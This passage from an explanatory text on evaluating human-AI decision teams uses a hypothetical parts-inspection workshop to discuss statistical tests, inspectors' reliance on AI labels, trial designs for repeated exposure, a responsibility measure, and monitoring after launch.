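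$$L = \hat\Delta - 1.645\,\frac{\hat\sigma}{\sqrt n} .$$

Here $\hat\Delta$ is the average advantage per part, $\hat\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that advantage across parts, and $n$ is the number of parts. The bound for the comparison with the system alone is 0.022 − 0.023, just below zero. For the comparison with the inspector alone, suppose that the label improved her answer on 82 parts and worsened it on 58, which gives a bound of 0.005. The workshop has then shown that the inspector does better with the label than without it, but not yet that the two together do better than the system alone.

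The harder comparison determines how many parts the test needs. For at least an 80% chance of passing both, Khosravi and Huo's approximate formula is

$$n \ge (1.645+1.282)^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2} ,$$

which gives about 3,400 parts for this inspector. An ideal inspector would need only about 1,000, because her advantage is larger and she overrules the label less often.

### Locating the loss

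The inspector made 10 more errors than an ideal inspector would, which could also be due to chance. The kinds of error she made are more informative than the total. The table shows the expected errors in 1,000 parts for an ideal inspector and for four inspectors who each have one fault.

| Fault | Her thresholds after "faulty" and "sound" | Label "faulty": sound parts scrapped | Label "faulty": faulty parts passed | Label "sound": sound parts scrapped | Label "sound": faulty parts passed | All errors |
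|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.71, 1.06 | 145 | 28 | 16 | 33 | 221 |
| Order: she looks less carefully because the label is already there | −0.71, 1.06 | 136 | 55 | 22 | 32 | 245 |
| Message: the system signals only faults, and she ignores its silence | −0.71, −0.35 | 145 | 28 | 69 | 6 | 248 |
| Belief: she acts as if half the parts were sound, and assumes the system does too | −0.31, 1.31 | 118 | 61 | 10 | 39 | 228 |
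| Reliance: she shifts her thresholds half as far as she should | −0.53, 0.36 | 134 | 40 | 39 | 16 | 230 |

A wrong belief moves both thresholds in the same direction, so she misses more faults after either label. Too little reliance moves the thresholds towards each other, so she overrules both labels too often. A misunderstood message affects only the decisions that follow it.

In the imaginary test, the four kinds of error numbered 131, 44, 41 and 15. The workshop calculates the inspector's two thresholds from the share of sound parts she scrapped after each label. She scrapped 131 of the 191 sound parts that the system labelled "faulty" (69%), which gives a threshold of −0.48, and 41 of the 109 that it labelled "sound" (38%), which gives 0.31. The thresholds are 0.79 apart when they should be 1.77 apart, so she relies on the label too little. An ideal inspector would scrap only about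 16 sound parts after a "sound" label, and the difference from her 41 is far too large to blame on chance.

The order fault leaves the thresholds where they should be but lowers her sensitivity. Her $d'$, calculated separately for the parts with each label, would be about 0.8 instead of 1. Her $d'$ would also fall if she adopted the label on some parts, so the workshop also has to test her answering before she sees the label. If her $d'$ recovers, the order was probably at fault.

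Real inspectors can have several faults at once, so the workshop should change one thing at a time and check each change on new parts. It should also calculate the ideal from the measured sensitivities and correlation, or it may blame the inspector for an unavoidable loss.

### When earlier labels change later decisions

Many trials randomize, case by case, whether to show the AI's output. The workshop could do this by hiding the label on a random half of the parts, but the same inspector would then judge both halves. She would judge the labelled parts with only half the practice in using labels that she would get in normal work. She would also be used to having labels, so she may do better or worse on the unlabelled parts than an inspector who never had them.

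Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials and found that only 51 dealt with this problem. They calculate the resulting bias in three simple models. In one, people gradually learn when to follow the algorithm, depending on how often they have recently seen its output. If constant exposure would eventually raise their accuracy by 2 percentage points, a long trial that shows the output on half the cases would find a gain of only 1 point.

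In another model, people start to ignore the algorithm after seeing it make errors, and the same trial then makes it look more useful than it would be in constant use. In a long trial, this bias is largest for an algorithm that is right 75% of the time, which is about how often the workshop's system is right.

Wang and Baiocchi recommend estimating four effects. Suppose that after eight weeks, inspectors who have never had labels are right on 75% of parts, those who get them for the first time on 76%, those who have always had them on 78%, and those who have just lost them on 73%.

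| Effect | Comparison | Result in points |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | First label now, against never | +1 |
| Habituation | Always, against first label now | +2 |
| Global | Always, against never | +3 |
| Skilling | Just lost the labels, against never | −2 |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects, and their signs suggest what to do. If labels do harm at first and help later, inspectors should practise on parts that don't matter. If labels help at first but the benefit then shrinks, people may be following them blindly or ignoring them, and Wang and Baiocchi suggest interviews to find out which. A negative skilling effect means people have become worse at working alone.

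They propose estimating all four with a "stepped double wedge" trial, which randomises people instead of cases. Some people always have the algorithm, some never have it, and others gain or lose it at different times. For a trial with only two periods, their formula assigns about 31% of people to never having the algorithm, 25% to always having it, 25% to gaining it and 18% to losing it.

The design assumes that the algorithm doesn't change during the trial and that people don't influence each other. If inspectors discuss the system, the trial may have to randomise whole workshops.

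The double wedge also needs a lot of people. In simulations where people increasingly followed the algorithm, it estimated the global effect more accurately than case-by-case randomisation only with more than about 175 people if exposure had a strong influence, or about 3,700 if the influence was weak. With fewer people, the case-by-case trial was more accurate because its estimates, though biased, varied less. A trial that gives each person the algorithm either always or never estimates the global effect more efficiently, but it can't separate the other three effects.

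### How much the inspector decides

A workshop may also want to know how much of the outcome depends on the inspector, especially if she will take the blame for errors. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, define her responsibility as the share of the uncertainty about her final answer that remains once someone knows the label:

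$$\text{responsibility} = \frac{H(X\mid Y)}{H(X)} .$$

$X$ is her final answer and $Y$ is the label. $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For a yes-or-no answer, it is 1 bit if both answers are equally likely and 0 if one is certain. The result is 0% if the label determines her answer and 100% if her answer is unrelated to it.

In the imaginary test, she scrapped 813 of the 1,000 parts, so the entropy of her answers is 0.695 bits. The system labelled 829 parts "faulty", and she passed 104 of these, which leaves 0.545 bits of entropy within that group. It labelled 171 parts "sound", and she scrapped 88 of these, which leaves 0.999 bits. The average, weighted by how often each label occurs, is 0.623 bits. Her responsibility is 0.623/0.695, or 90%. An ideal inspector's would be 69%, so this inspector determines more of the outcome than she should.

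In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer compared calculated, measured and felt responsibility experimentally. In the first experiment, 60 students acted as quality inspectors. They judged whether an item was defective from the length of a rectangle, with a red or green signal from the system as advice. Calculated responsibility assumes ideal use of the signal, while measured responsibility comes from the students' actual answers. Felt responsibility is the average of three questionnaire items, on a scale from 1 to 7.

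| Student's $d'$ | System's $d'$ | Calculated | Measured | Felt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| 2.3 | 1 | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The largest gap is in the second row, where weak inspectors had a good system. They took on almost four times as much responsibility as they should have, and reached a $d'$ of 2.0 when simply following the system would have given them 2.3. A second experiment repeated this condition with 30 other students and measured their responsibility at 43%. The students' feelings about their contribution closely followed the measured values, but seemed to depend more on how good they thought the system was than on what they had contributed.

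Douer and Meyer calculate that the person's responsibility falls below 20% when the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the person and both weigh the errors in the same way. The person can then have full authority to overrule the machine and still make little difference to what happens. They give the extreme example of a weapons operator in a closed room who presses a button whenever a light comes on. This satisfies a rule that a human must approve each decision, but the operator has no control over the outcome. If she is to be held responsible for it, she needs evidence that the machine lacks. Otherwise, the organisation should stop presenting her as the safeguard.

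The responsibility value doesn't show how carefully or how well the inspector works. An ideal user of a much better system would have a low value, while an inspector who tossed a coin would score 100%. The value also doesn't show whether she followed the machine or reached the same answer independently. Suppose half the parts are faulty and the inspector and the machine are each right 95% of the time, with independent errors. Her responsibility would be only 45%, even if she never saw the machine's label. The workshop should therefore also calculate the value for her unaided answers, and attribute only the drop from that figure to the label.

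The measure is an average, so it can't show who was responsible for a particular accident. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, propose two other measures for that purpose. One compares how much the person's own information and the machine's information contributed to the conclusion she should have drawn. The other rates how reasonable her action was, given what she knew at the time. For repeated decisions, they recommend calculating the average only from periods when neither the person nor the system was changing.

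### Monitoring after launch

Few workplaces stay that stable for long. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) divide human oversight into three layers. In the workshop, the inspector would correct individual labels, an engineer would look for trends in the records, and a compliance officer would check that the workshop meets its legal and contractual duties. For each layer, an organisation should write down which signals people monitor, how often they do so, and who may intervene.

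The limits in the next table come from calculations for the workshop, and other workplaces would need their own.

| What to monitor | How | When to re-examine the design |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Dismantle a random sample of parts | More than 35% or fewer than 20% are sound |
| System updates | Run the new version on stored sensor readings from the test | The calculated cost for this inspector rises |
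| Overruled labels | Count them in the records | Below 7% or above 18% of parts |
| Unaided skill | Have her judge some parts without labels | Her $d'$ falls below 0.8 |

If the share of sound parts rises from 30% to 35% and nobody adjusts the arrangement, the pair makes about 6 more errors per 1,000 parts than it would with adjustment. At 40%, it makes about 17 more, which is over half the number of errors that adding the second decider had prevented. If the share falls to 20%, it makes only about 4 more. The frequency of "faulty" labels is a poor indicator of these shifts, because it drops by just 1.4 percentage points when the share of sound parts rises by 5. The workshop would need about 3,000 labels to notice that drop, but could detect the same shift by dismantling about 340 parts.

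Before installing an update, the workshop can calculate the inspector's expected cost from the new version's error rates and her measured thresholds. The unannounced move to a threshold of 0.16 harms an inspector who used the old labels perfectly, but it would help the one in the imaginary test, who relies on labels too little. Her expected cost would fall from 0.231 to 0.227 even if she changed nothing. If an update would raise the inspector's expected cost, the workshop should retrain her first or keep the old version.

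Falling disagreement is harder to interpret. The inspector in the test overruled 19% of labels, and an ideal one would overrule 12%, so a fall from 19% to 12% may mean that she is learning. If the rate keeps falling to 7%, she is probably shifting her thresholds about one and a half times as far as she should. In clinical case studies, Campagner and colleagues found a "dominance trap", in which people corrected the AI less when it was much stronger than they were, and the pair could lose its advantage over the AI. A falling overruling rate is a reason to repeat the test, because the rate doesn't distinguish correct overrulings from mistaken ones and so can't show whether this has happened.

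The workshop can also collect the missing comparison during normal work. Khosravi and Huo suggest repeating a random selection of cases without the AI, or without the human. Cases whose result is hard to predict get a higher chance of selection, and expensive ones a lower chance. To correct for this, a case with a one-in-five chance of selection counts five times in the analysis. The system's own answers are already in the records, so the workshop only has to pay for unaided human judgments, which must come from someone who hasn't seen the label.

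The workshop needs about 1,000 such judgments to tell a $d'$ of 0.8 from a $d'$ of 1 with reasonable confidence. These judgments also show only the inspector's current ability. If a year with the system has weakened her unaided judgment, the pair's advantage over her will seem larger than it was at the start, even though the pair's decisions are no better. The workshop should therefore keep the results from before the launch and compare the pair with those as well.
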